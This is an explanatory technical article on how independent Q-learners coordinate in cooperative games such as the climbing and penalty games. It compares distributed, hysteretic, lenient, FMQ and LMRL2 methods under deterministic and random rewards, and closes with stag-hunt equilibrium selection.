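| (a, a) | 11 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 | a and a |
| (a, b) | -30 | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 | a and a |

The agents first follow the same path to (b, b) as ordinary Q-learners. They then switch to a after a single round in which both happen to explore it, whereas an ordinary learner would need a long run of such rounds. The penalty in the last row, which comes from agent 2 exploring b, does not make them switch back.

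The update removes shadowing because each action's value becomes the highest reward in its row or column. The action with the highest value is therefore part of an optimal joint action, so it can't shadow anything better under Fulda and Ventura's definition.

### Why the agents choose the same optimum

In the penalty game, a and c both end up with a value of 10, so the update alone doesn't determine which one the agents should play. The second rule leads them to choose the same action because both receive the same reward in the same round.

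If the team earns 10 for the first time when both agents play a, each agent's value for a rises to 10. No other action has earned that much, so a becomes the current action of both. If they later play c together, its value also rises to 10, but neither agent switches because that isn't strictly higher than the value of a. The same argument works in any repeated game with deterministic rewards, whatever the number of agents and optima.

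*Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) tested a version of the optimistic update without this rule, using a learning rate of 0.1 and ordinary Boltzmann exploration. Over 3,000 trials, it reached the optimum 95.8% of the time in the climbing game but only 50.6% of the time in the penalty game at k = -100, about what two agents would achieve by picking a or c at random. Ordinary Q-learning did better in the penalty game, at 64%, because its values still reflect which of the two actions the partner plays more often.

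### What the guarantee requires

According to Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning provably finds optimal policies in cooperative games with deterministic rewards and transitions, including games with several states. The guarantee fails when rewards are random, because an agent never lowers a value estimate that a lucky reward has raised.

The agents also have to try the best joint action at least once, which is a stronger requirement than each agent trying all of its own actions. Two agents at (b, b) in the climbing game try (a, a) about once in 900 rounds at a fixed ε of 0.1, but they may never try it if ε falls as 1/t. Distributed Q-learning therefore works best with exploration that doesn't fade. Continued exploration can't lower a value or displace a good current action.

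The wait grows quickly with the number of agents. If a particular joint action required all five agents in a team to explore, and each had three actions, they would try it about once in 24 million rounds at the same exploration rate.

In the climbing game, distributed Q-learning found the optimum in all 10,000 of Wei and Luke's trials, each of which lasted 15,000 rounds. Matignon and colleagues also reported a 100% success rate in 2012, over 500 trials, but the settings they list don't fully explain it. Their trials lasted 3,000 rounds, with a 10% chance per round that at least one agent explored, or about 5% for each agent. At those settings, agents that began at (b, b) would have only about a 58% chance of trying (a, a) together before the trial ended.

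The agents also learn nothing if their starting values are higher than every reward in the game, because no reward can raise those values. For example, subtracting 12 from every reward in the climbing game leaves (a, a) as the best joint action, but it then yields -1, so agents whose values start at 0 would never update them. To choose safe starting values, a designer has to know a lower bound on the rewards.

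The argument about ties also assumes that both agents learn from the same rounds. Suppose two agents have settled on (a, a) in the penalty game and a newcomer replaces agent 2. The newcomer will probably earn its first 10 by playing a. But if it first earns 10 by playing c while agent 1 is exploring c, it will adopt c. The team will then receive k in most rounds, and neither agent will ever change its current action, because penalties don't lower any values.

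### Learning slowly from bad outcomes

Hysteretic Q-learning, the method that Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, doesn't ignore penalties entirely. It uses a larger learning rate α for good news and a smaller one, β, for bad news:

- if r ≥ Q(a), then Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))
- if r < Q(a), then Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a))

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a penalty of -30 lowers a value of 4 to 3.66, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.1.

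The ratio β/α sets the degree of optimism. When β = α, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and when β = 0, values never fall. (Wei and Luke write that β = 0 gives more or less regular Q-learning, which is a slip.) Between these extremes, if the learning rates are small and the partner's behaviour is steady, a value settles where the upward and downward steps balance. For action a against a random partner, with β/α = 0.1, this happens when

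11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + Q],

which gives Q = 6.67. By the same calculation, agent 1 values b at 4.76 and c at 4.17, and agent 2 values them at 3.33 and 5.42. Both agents now rank a first, although ordinary averages put c first.

How small β/α must be depends on the game. In the climbing game, agent 1 ranks a first against a random partner if the ratio is below 1/5, and agent 2 does so if it is below 1/7. In the penalty game, a and c rank above b only if the ratio is below 8/(−k). At k = −100 the limit is 0.08, so a ratio of 0.1 is slightly too high for either optimal action to rank first initially.

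Yet in the 2007 tests, hysteretic learners with that ratio reached an optimum in 99.8% of penalty-game trials at k = -100 and 99.5% of climbing-game trials. A small shift in the partner's behaviour is enough to explain this. If the partner plays a in 40% of rounds and b and c in 30% each, a hysteretic learner's values settle at about 2.2 for a, 1.6 for b and -1.6 for c, so a now ranks first. A learner that ignored penalties would still value a and c equally at 10, so a little sensitivity to penalties helps the agents agree.

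All methods in that experiment used the same exploration schedule, in which the temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by 1% each round. With that schedule, ordinary Q-learners reached the optimum in only 12.1% of climbing-game trials, so the unequal learning rates made a large difference in both games.

### Forgiving early mistakes

An agent has most reason to ignore low rewards early on, when its partner is still trying actions that it will later drop. In lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed in 2006, an agent ignores low rewards often at first and less often as it gains experience.

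A simplified version shows how much forgiveness the climbing game requires. Suppose an agent tries an action n times against a random partner and keeps only the best of the n rewards. With n = 3, the chance that action a brings 11 at least once is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, and the chance that it brings -30 all three times is 1/27. Otherwise the best reward is 0. The expected value of a is therefore (19 × 11 − 30)/27 = 6.63. The other values follow in the same way:

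| Rewards compared | Agent 1's values for a, b, c | Agent 2's values for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -6.33, -5.67, 1.67 | -6.33, -7.67, 3.67 |
| Best of 2 | 2.78, 2.56, 2.78 | 2.78, 0.56, 5.00 |
| Best of 3 | 6.63, 5.37, 3.52 | 6.63, 3.81, 5.52 |

With the best of two, agent 1 is indifferent between a and c, but agent 2 still clearly prefers c. With the best of three, both choose a.

Agents need to ignore more low rewards when the penalty is larger, though not many more. In the penalty game, when an agent judges each action by the best of n rewards and its partner acts at random, the two optimal actions score higher on average than b if the penalty k is above −8(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ). This limit is −8 for single rewards, −40 for the best of two, −152 for the best of three and −520 for the best of four.

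The algorithm that Panait and colleagues describe doesn't collect rewards in batches. It gives each action its own temperature, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays that action. A reward at least as high as the action's current value always counts. A lower one counts only with probability

0.01 + 2.5^(−2T),

where T is the action's temperature. This probability is about 1% after 1,000 tries of the action, 19% after 1,250, 62% after 1,500 and 97% after 2,000. The agent thus learns almost exclusively from good outcomes for a long time and then becomes close to an ordinary Q-learner. Temperature also controls exploration, which fades over the same period.

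In tests with 7,500 rounds per run, lenient learners reached (a, a) in 99.2% of climbing-game runs and (b, b) in the rest. In the penalty game at k = -10, they reached an optimum in every run, with (a, a) and (c, c) about equally common. The climbing result is more informative because ordinary Q-learners can also do well in this penalty game. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) reports that they succeeded in more than 99.9% of runs in a similar test at k = -10.

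Agents can also save effort by discounting bad outcomes most heavily early in learning. Panait and colleagues tested this in cooperative coevolution on their game with a broad peak of 950 and a narrow peak of 1,050. Every method could evaluate 17,600 joint actions. Scoring each candidate with a single partner gave an average final reward of 960, barely above the lower peak. Scoring each candidate by its best result with nine partners raised the average to 1,042. Starting with ten partners and dropping to two after five rounds of evaluation gave 1,047, a small but statistically significant improvement over any fixed number from one to ten. Extra partners gave the learners little new information once the populations had begun to settle.

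Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, modelled lenient Q-learning and lenient coevolution with replicator equations. They concluded that lenience gives learners more accurate information about the benefits of their actions and makes them more likely to reach the optimum. This information is more accurate about what an action could earn once the partner has learned too, rather than what it earns with the current partner. They also found that the degree of lenience mattered far more than the type of algorithm.

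### When only one agent is lenient

The calculations so far assume that both agents use the same method. Sullivan and colleagues also tested mixed pairs in the climbing game, running 30 sets of 1,000 runs for each pair:

| Pair | Runs that reached (a, a) |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary Q-learners | 46.3% |
| One ordinary and one lenient learner | 46.9% |
| Two lenient learners | 99.2% |

Making only one agent lenient brought almost no improvement. Its ordinary partner still learned to avoid a, and when mixed pairs failed, they tended to end at (c, c). Changing only one agent did help with FMQ, a method that favours actions that have often brought their highest reward. An FMQ agent and an ordinary learner reached (a, a) in more than 99.9% of runs.

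Two ordinary learners succeeded in 46% of runs, almost three times the 16% that Matignon and colleagues reported in 2012. Sullivan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and 7,500 rounds, compared with 0.9 and 1,000 rounds in the 2012 test, and reduced the temperature by only 0.05% per round. Slower learning over more rounds can therefore help ordinary Q-learners in the climbing game more than the 2012 result suggests, but they still failed in over half of the runs.

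### Success rates and tuning

The 2012 survey by Matignon and colleagues compared several methods, with 500 trials for each game:

| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = -100 | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | 97% | Falling, tuned for each game |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | Fixed |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | Falling |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | Fixed |

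WoLF-PHC keeps ordinary Q-values but changes its action probabilities in small steps towards the action with the highest value. It takes larger steps when its current probabilities are doing worse than their average over time. This protects it to some extent from a partner's exploration, but it has no special way of discounting penalties. Wei and Luke found that it succeeded in 3.9% of trials in the climbing game.

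WoLF-PHC's score of 0% in the penalty game doesn't hold generally. It reached an optimum in all 30 of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's runs at a mean penalty of -100, and in the 2012 survey it succeeded in every trial of the deterministic penalty game for two to five agents. Step size may explain the difference. In the two standard games, WoLF-PHC's largest step was 0.0001 per round, so no action's probability could rise by more than 0.5 even in the longest trials in the comparison, which lasted 5,000 rounds. The agents would have played almost at random for much of each trial, which makes b look best at k = -100. In the game for two to five agents, the largest steps were 6 to 60 times as big.

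Results from a game with several states, designed by Boutilier, support optimism. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a route on which both agents must then pick the same action. Matching gives a reward above 7, and a mismatch gives k. With fixed exploration and k = -100, distributed and hysteretic learners found the best outcome in all 200 trials of the deterministic version. Ordinary Q-learners found it in 6% of trials and WoLF-PHC in 8%.

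Distributed Q-learning needs the least tuning of these methods. It has no learning rate, and the exploration rate matters little as long as the agents explore enough to find the optimum. Hysteretic learners need two learning rates and, according to Matignon and colleagues, a carefully chosen schedule for reducing exploration. These settings depend on each other, because agents must be more optimistic when their partners explore more. Optimism brought no benefit in the deterministic penalty game with five agents, where reducing exploration slowly was already enough. Ordinary Q-learners reached an optimum in 100% of trials, while hysteretic learners with the same exploration schedule did so in 91%.

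Lenient learners have more settings still, including the starting temperature, its rate of decline and the two constants that turn temperature into forgiveness. Matignon and colleagues left them out of the 2012 comparison because they found them too difficult to tune. In 2016 Wei and Luke addressed this with LMRL2, a revised version that also works in games with several states. It ignores a lower reward with probability

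e^(−1/(θT)),

where T is again the action's temperature and θ sets how long forgiveness lasts. In their twelve test games, they never had to change more than one setting from its default.

For the climbing game, they set θ to 10 million. With this θ and temperatures that start at 50 and fall by 0.5% per try, an agent ignores at least 99% of lower rewards until it has tried an action about 3,000 times. LMRL2 reached the optimum in 9,999 of 10,000 trials. The best hysteretic setting they found for this game was similarly extreme, with β at a thousandth of α, and it reached the optimum in every trial.

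LMRL2 has no explicit rule for choosing between equally good actions, so in the penalty game it relies on chance to make one agent favour a or c, and the other then follows. This can take thousands of rounds when forgiveness lasts very long. In one run, the values of both actions stayed near 10 until about round 6,500, when agent 1 settled on a, and agent 2 followed some 250 rounds later. Even so, all 1,000 trials succeeded at each value of θ that Wei and Luke tested between 1 and 100,000. High starting values were a more serious problem. In the climbing game, LMRL2's success rate fell quickly as these were set further above 10, because the agents spent their forgiving period rejecting nearly every reward.

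## What happens when the rewards themselves are random?

When rewards are random, an agent that gives little weight to bad outcomes may come to prefer an action that only occasionally gives a high reward. A joint action that gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth 7 on average, but an agent that remembers only its highest reward values it at 14. Methods that solved the climbing game in almost every trial fail much more often when the rewards are random, although some do far better than others.

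### Why a low reward is hard to interpret

A low reward can occur because the partner has changed its preferred action, because it was exploring, or because the team was unlucky. The agent should adapt to a changed preference but ignore the result of exploration. It should count bad luck in full, because luck is part of what a joint action is worth. An independent learner sees the same number in all three cases, so it cannot tell which response is right.

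Suppose agent 1 receives 14 in half of the rounds in which it plays b and 0 in the other half. Two different games could produce these rewards. In the first, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, and the partner always plays b. In the second, the rewards are fixed at 14 for (b, b) and 0 for (b, c), and the partner plays b and c equally often. The agents can average no more than 7 from b in the first game, but in the second they could get 14 every time by both playing b. As long as the partner's behaviour stays the same, agent 1 cannot use its own actions and rewards to tell which game it is in, however many rounds it plays.

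Kapetanakis and Kudenko designed two random versions of the climbing game to test this. In the partially stochastic version, only one cell is random. Where a cell holds two numbers, each occurs with a probability of 50%:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| b | -30 | 14 or 0 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the fully stochastic version, every cell is random:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
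|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 or 12 | 5 or -65 | 8 or -8 |
| b | 5 or -65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| c | 8 or -8 | 12 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

The best joint action is still (a, a), with an average of 11, and (b, b) still averages 7. Wei and Luke describe all the averages as unchanged from the original game, but in the table above, from Matignon and colleagues, (c, b) averages 6 instead of 0. That makes the game symmetric, so against a partner choosing at random, either agent now averages -6.33 for a, -5.67 for b and 3.67 for c.

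### How luck misleads an optimist

Distributed Q-learning keeps only the highest reward received for each action, so in the partially stochastic game it values b at 14 and a at 11. Both agents then play b and receive an average reward of 7. In 2012, Matignon and colleagues found that the method reached the optimum in 7% of trials, compared with 100% in the deterministic game. The few successful trials may have ended before the agents ever received the 14.

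Wei and Luke got 28% from the same method by tuning its exploration rate, and the best rate they found was zero. Distributed Q-learning normally needs to keep exploring to find the optimum, but here exploration also leads the agents to the misleading reward of 14. They cannot recover from it because the method never lowers a value.

Hysteretic learners lower their values, but slowly. If the partner always plays b, a hysteretic learner's value for b settles at 14/(1 + β/α), where β is its learning rate for rewards below its current value and α is its rate for rewards above it. At a ratio β/α of 0.1, this value is 12.7, which is higher than 11, the most that a can ever bring. The value falls below 11 only if the ratio exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27. But agent 2 ranks a first against a random partner only if the ratio is below 1/7, or about 0.14, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions.

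The agents can still succeed if they settle on a before b. At a ratio of 0.1, agent 1 still ranks a first against a random partner, but its lead over b shrinks from 1.9 points in the deterministic game to 0.5. Hysteretic learners reached the optimum in 60% of trials in the 2008 tests by Matignon and colleagues and in 82% in 2012. Their 2012 success rate in the fully stochastic game was 0%.

### Counting how often the best reward recurs

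A high reward that depends on chance keeps failing to recur even after the agents have coordinated. Kapetanakis and Kudenko built their method on this difference. It is called FMQ, for "frequency maximum Q-value", and it leaves the Q-learning update alone. Instead it changes the numbers that go into Boltzmann exploration, replacing Q(x) with

E(x) = Q(x) + w × F(x) × Qmax(x).

Qmax(x) is the highest reward that action x has earned so far, F(x) is the fraction of x's tries that earned that reward, and w is a weight, often set to 10. The second term is a bonus for actions that often earn their highest reward.

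With accurate estimates, a partner that acts at random and w = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Game and agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic or partially stochastic, agent 1 | 30.3 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Deterministic or partially stochastic, agent 2 | 30.3 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Fully stochastic, either agent | 13.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |

In the deterministic game, both agents rank action a first when w is above 6. The values are the same in the partially stochastic game, because a reward of 14 half the time adds as much to the bonus as a reward of 7 every time.

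The formula fails in the fully stochastic game. When both agents play a, they receive 12 in half of the rounds and 10 in the rest, and the 10 adds nothing to the bonus. Against a random partner, the bonus is therefore 2w for both a and c, which have the same best reward of 12. Since c has the higher average reward, a scores lower than c at every weight w. Even with perfect coordination, a can score lower than b: with w = 10, a scores 71 when the partner always plays a, while b scores 77 when the partner always plays b.

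Kapetanakis and Kudenko reported that their agents converged "almost always" to the optimum despite high miscoordination costs. In *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005), Kapetanakis, Kudenko and Strens acknowledged that the earlier approach failed when all rewards were random. In 2008 tests by Matignon and colleagues, FMQ had a 100% success rate in the deterministic climbing game, the penalty game at k = -100 and the partially stochastic climbing game, but 21% in the fully stochastic game.

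FMQ also depends heavily on its exploration schedule. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, it reached the optimum in only 23% of trials in the deterministic climbing game. Matignon and colleagues traced this to how FMQ counts tries and rewards. Suppose an agent has tried action a 99 times without success and then receives a reward of 11 for the first time. The count of best rewards restarts at 1, but the count of tries stands at 100, so F(a) is 0.01 and the bonus is 1.1 instead of 110. The agent therefore has almost no reason to repeat the action, even though it is the best in the game.

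### Recursive FMQ

Matignon and colleagues fixed the counting problem by setting F(x) to 1 whenever an action brings a new highest reward. After that, F(x) moves a small step towards 1 each time the reward recurs and a small step towards 0 each time it doesn't. They also removed the weight w by using F to interpolate between the average and the maximum:

E(x) = (1 − F(x)) Q(x) + F(x) Qmax(x).

If an action always brings its highest reward, E equals the value distributed Q-learning would store. If it almost never does, E is close to the ordinary Q-value. Agents using this method, called recursive FMQ, explore at a constant rate. They change their current action only when another has a higher E, a rule taken from distributed Q-learning.

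In the partially stochastic game, the first reward of 14 sets F(b) to 1 and E(b) to 14, so both agents switch to b. Each later reward of 0 lowers F(b). If both agents keep playing b without exploring, F(b) settles around one half and E(b) around 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. When they coordinate on a, F(a) = 1 and E(a) = 11, which is 0.5 higher. Exploration widens the gap because it interrupts the joint plays of b that can yield 14. At ε = 0.1, the long-run values for agent 1 are about 10.9 for a and 9.6 for b.

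However, the method works partly because the odds in this game are even. If (b, b) gave a reward of 35 one time in five and nothing otherwise, its average would still be 7, but E(b) would be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 35 = 12.6. With exploration at ε = 0.1, E(b) would be about 11.2, still higher than a's value. The original FMQ formula doesn't have this weakness, because a reward of 35 one time in five adds the same bonus as a reward of 7 every time.

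Recursive FMQ reached the optimum of the partially stochastic game in 100% of trials in both the 2008 and 2012 comparisons. In the fully stochastic game, it succeeded in 35% of trials in 2008 and 58% in 2012. The 58% rate was the best result for this game in either comparison, but Matignon and colleagues still counted it as a failure to coordinate.

With recursive FMQ, a single penalty can lower E(a) much more in the fully stochastic game than in the partially stochastic one. Otherwise the fully stochastic game should be easier, because E is 11.5 when the agents coordinate on a and 10.5 when they coordinate on b. In the partially stochastic game, F(a) is close to 1 when the agents coordinate on a, so E(a) hardly depends on the average. With learning rates of 0.1 for Q and 0.05 for F, one reward of -30 lowers E(a) from 11 to 10.8. In the fully stochastic game, F(a) is only about 0.5, so half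 of E(a) comes from the average, and the penalty can be -65. One such reward lowers E(a) from 11.5 to 7.5, which may be enough for another action to overtake it.

### Optimism that fades

Lenient learners ignore most low rewards at first and fewer as they gain experience, which avoids the conflict that hysteretic learners face. The probability that a lenient learner accepts a low reward has the same effect on average as the ratio β/α. It starts near 0, which keeps the agent optimistic enough to see how good a can be, and rises towards 1, which lets it learn that b is worth only 7.

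In LMRL2, Wei and Luke's version, the agent stops exploring when the average temperature of its actions drops below 2. By then it may well prefer b in the partially stochastic game, since it has ignored most of the zeros. If it does, it plays only b from then on, so only b's temperature keeps falling. With Wei and Luke's setting for this game, the agent accepts more than 27% of low rewards after about 1,930 tries of b, and its value for b then falls below 11. Its value for a is still near 11 from when it was exploring, so it switches to a.

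If its partner is still playing b, the agent now receives -30. But the agent has played action a far less often, so it still ignores nearly every low reward from it. The partner now ignores fewer of the low rewards from b, so the same -30 soon pushes it towards a as well. Wei and Luke observed this kind of escape in the fully stochastic game, where an agent that had stopped exploring moved to a after its values for the other actions had fallen.

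They compared LMRL2 with six other methods, tuning each one for each game and running 10,000 trials of 15,000 rounds. The comparison includes SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral"), which extends recursive FMQ to games with several states. These are the percentages of trials that reached the optimum:

| Method | Deterministic | Partially stochastic | Fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
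| WoLF-PHC | 3.9% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| FMQ | 99.6% | 98.6% | 38.9% |
| SOoN | 100% | 99.95% | 87.2% |
| LMRL2 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

Ordinary Q-learning did about equally badly in all three games. It estimates average rewards, which the added randomness barely changes, so it fails for the same reason as before. Randomness mainly hurts the methods that had overcome the penalties by giving them less weight.

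The results for LMRL2 depend on how long the agents keep ignoring many of their low rewards, which the parameter θ controls. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 million in the deterministic game, 1,000 in the partially stochastic game and 10 in the fully stochastic one. With those settings, an agent ignores at least half of the low rewards from an action until it has tried that action about 3,900, 2,100 and 1,200 times, respectively. The noisier the game, the sooner the agents had to stop ignoring so many low rewards. Someone who doesn't know how noisy a task is, or what its best reward would be, has no direct way to choose θ.

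Even agents that find (a, a) can lose it again, which Wei and Luke call optimal policy destruction. In one run of the fully stochastic game with ordinary Boltzmann exploration, both agents valued a most highly at about round 2,000. They were no longer very forgiving but were still exploring, and by about round 2,500 they had moved to (c, c). Ending exploration abruptly prevents many of these losses but not all, because the two agents don't stop exploring at the same moment and a few bad rewards can still drag down the value of a.

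### Random rewards combined with penalties

The climbing games always include penalties, so they can't show what randomness does without them. Boutilier's game with several states allows a cleaner comparison. Matignon and colleagues made its safe route pay 14 or 0 with equal chance instead of a fixed 7, and ran 200 trials for each setting. These are the percentages of trials in which the agents learned to take the better route, where a mismatch pays k:

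| Method | k = 0, random | k = -100, fixed | k = -100, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100% | 6% | 12% |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 8% | 14% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without a penalty, only distributed Q-learning failed when rewards were random. It always took the safe route because it retained the reward of 14. Hysteretic learners could handle either a penalty or random rewards, but not reliably both. Matignon and colleagues had raised β/α from 0.1 to 0.5 to handle the random rewards, which made the agents more sensitive to the penalty of -100.

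### More than two agents

A larger team makes each reward harder to interpret, because more partners could have caused it. Matignon and colleagues tested this in their penalty game for two to five agents, in which the best joint actions bring 10. With random rewards, 500 trials per setting gave these success rates:

| Agents | Rounds per trial | Ordinary | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
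|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 98% | 0% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 56% | 94% |

Ordinary Q-learners never failed in this game when the rewards were fixed, so randomness seems to have reduced their success rate with five agents from 100% to 10%.

But the random version also changed the average rewards. When at least half play b and the rest play c, the team receives 12 or 6, an average of 9, instead of a fixed 2. This made the poor equilibrium almost as good as the optimum, so it would be harder to leave even without any randomness. Ordinary Q-learners had no such trouble with random rewards in the climbing game or in Boutilier's game, so the higher average probably accounts for much of their decline here. When a trial ended at b, the team also fell short of the optimum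 by only 1 point per round on average, instead of 8.

Distributed Q-learning failed completely because it compared a 12 for b with a 10 for a. Recursive FMQ's success is harder to explain. If all agents play b without exploring, E(b) averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.5, which is higher than the 10 they get for coordinating on a. One possible reason is that E(b) fluctuates with every reward while E(a) stays close to 10. A run of 6s can push E(b) below 10, and since all the agents receive the same rewards, they may switch to a at about the same time. After that, no similar run of low rewards would make them switch back.

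### What can be guaranteed without seeing actions

If the agents agree in advance on when they may change their actions, they can distinguish random variation in the rewards from the effects of their partners' behaviour. While nobody changes, the joint action is fixed, so any variation in the reward must be due to chance. Kapetanakis and colleagues reported that agents using a shared action-selection protocol of this kind almost always reached the optimum, even with fully random rewards and high penalties.

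A much cruder scheme illustrates why such a protocol works. Each agent picks an action at random, plays it for a phase of 50 rounds and records the average reward. After 40 phases, each agent permanently returns to the action it played in the phase with the highest average. Because the agents all received the same rewards, they choose the same phase and reproduce its joint action without knowing what it was.

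In the fully stochastic climbing game, the chance that at least one of the 40 phases uses (a, a) is 1 − (8/9)⁴⁰, or 99%. The average reward in a (b, b) phase has a standard error of about 1, so it is very unlikely to reach 11. The scheme therefore finds the optimum about 99% of the time in 2,000 rounds. The agents would also choose the same optimum in the penalty game, because they would all remember the same phase.

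The scheme needs a shared clock, and every agent must receive exactly the same reward. If each agent's rewards had separate noise, one agent might remember an (a, a) phase of the penalty game as the best while the other remembers a (c, c) phase. The number of phases needed grows with the number of joint actions. Five agents with three actions each would need about 1,100 phases, or 56,000 rounds, for the same 99% chance of trying a particular joint action. Seven agents with six actions each would need about 64 million rounds.

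Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a related method in 2004 and proved that it converges. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps its Q-values in a list instead of a table with one entry per action, and all agents select the same position in their lists in each round. If the seventh entry is action a in agent 1's list and action b in agent 2's, then the seventh value in both lists is an estimate for (a, b). This makes the agents joint-action learners even though they cannot see each other's actions. Like other joint-action learners, each agent needs enough entries to cover the joint actions. Matignon and colleagues considered even a version with shortened lists hard to apply to large games with many states.

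Even with long phases, agents that switch only to better replies between phases, as in Arslan and Yüksel's decentralized Q-learning, will stay at (b, b) once they reach it. To reach the optimum, they must sometimes try policies together that look worse and compare how well the whole team does.

In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2022), Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel gave a guarantee of optimality that covers games with several states. Their method works on two timescales, with a variant of Q-learning running on the faster one, and each agent uses its own actions and the state of the whole environment. Earlier guarantees of this kind had assumed a game with only one state, an explicit coordination mechanism or agents that share their actions. Even when convergence is guaranteed, agents that know nothing about the rewards in advance still have to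 search, because they can't rule out a joint action they have never tried.

Another approach, payoff-based learning, assumes the same limits on information. In a method Marden, Young and Pao published in 2014, each agent remembers an action and the payoff it brought, and is either "content" or "discontent". A content agent repeats its action and rarely experiments, but it may become discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent agent chooses at random, and is more likely to become content again when its payoff is high. If the experimentation parameter ε is small enough, the agents spend most of their time at the joint actions with the highest total payoff, provided that every group of agents is affected by the agents outside it.

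This guarantee concerns the share of time the agents spend at the optimum, and they never settle there permanently. In a student report on algorithms of this type, Taupin (2022) discusses lowering ε during learning, as in simulated annealing, a search method that gradually makes fewer random moves. Long waits between experiments are a problem even before ε falls. In a team of n agents, a content agent experiments with probability at most εⁿ in each round. At ε = 0.1, that averages at most once in 100 rounds for each agent in a team of two, and once in 100,000 rounds for each agent in a team of five.

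The method also assumes that a joint action always gives the same payoff. In the fully stochastic climbing game, agents at (a, a) would receive 10 in some rounds and 12 in others, and each change could make them discontent with the best joint action.

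## Is settling for the safe action a mistake?

The safe action is often the right choice for each agent alone. In the climbing game with a random partner, switching from c to a would lower the team's average payoff by 8 points per round. An agent that can't influence its partner and knows nothing about what the partner will do has no better option than c.

Settling for the safe action is arguably a mistake, because each agent's uncertainty about its partner comes from the learning process itself. Each agent avoids action a because it was penalised for playing it while the other explored, and neither would have a reason to avoid it if both played it. The agents also share a goal, so neither needs to guard against being exploited. If they train in a simulator, penalties during training do no real harm, and only the final behaviour matters.

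Game theorists have mostly studied this conflict in games with individual payoffs, where caution is easier to justify.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each of two players chooses between hunting a stag, which takes two people, and a safe action that works alone. Each player receives its own payoff:

| Own action | Partner hunts | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 10 | k |
| Play safe | 2 | 2 |

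Hunting together and playing safe together are both equilibria. Hunting together is payoff-dominant because both players earn more there. Risk dominance, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten (1988), compares how much a player loses at each equilibrium by switching actions while the other player doesn't. A player who switches loses 8 at the hunting equilibrium and 2 − k at the safe one. The safe equilibrium is risk-dominant when 2 − k is greater than 8, which happens when k is below −6.

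The same threshold follows from a player's beliefs. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting has the higher average payoff when

p > (2 − k)/(10 − k).

This threshold is 20% at k = 0, 50% at k = -6 and 93% at k = -100. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to take either action should therefore choose the safe action once k is below -6.

With a shared reward, the partner of a lone hunter would also receive k instead of 2, so the "safe" action would have the same worst case as hunting. An agent that deviated alone from the hunting equilibrium would lose 10 − k, while one that deviated alone from the other equilibrium would lose 2 − k. The payoff-dominant equilibrium would therefore also be risk-dominant for every k, in line with the earlier argument about two-action games.

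### Which equilibrium survives rare mistakes

If agents keep making occasional mistakes, they will eventually leave any equilibrium, so the long-run question is what share of the time they spend at each one. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if that share approaches a positive number as the rate of mistakes approaches zero.

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which successful actions spread and players sometimes switch actions at random. Suppose 100 players play the stag hunt against one another with k = -10, and all move to the action that pays more on average. Hunting pays more only if over 60% of them hunt. Moving the population from playing safe to hunting therefore takes about 60 mistakes, while moving it back takes about 40. If each mistake has probability ε, these shifts have probabilities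 of order ε⁶⁰ and ε⁴⁰. As ε falls, the first becomes vanishingly rare compared with the second, so the population spends almost all its time playing safe.

Mailath and colleagues show that in large populations this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium of symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), many different players take turns choosing a best reply to incomplete information about past play. When mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium again typically prevails almost all the time.

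The result depends on how mistakes happen. Suppose players made mistakes 10% of the time when everyone played safe but 1% of the time when everyone hunted. The sixty mistakes needed to leave safe play would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and the forty needed to leave hunting about 10⁻⁸⁰, so the population would mostly hunt. The way players meet also matters. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, a review, describes a model in which the efficient equilibrium can be stochastically stable even though the other equilibrium is risk-dominant, and calls it one of very few such models.

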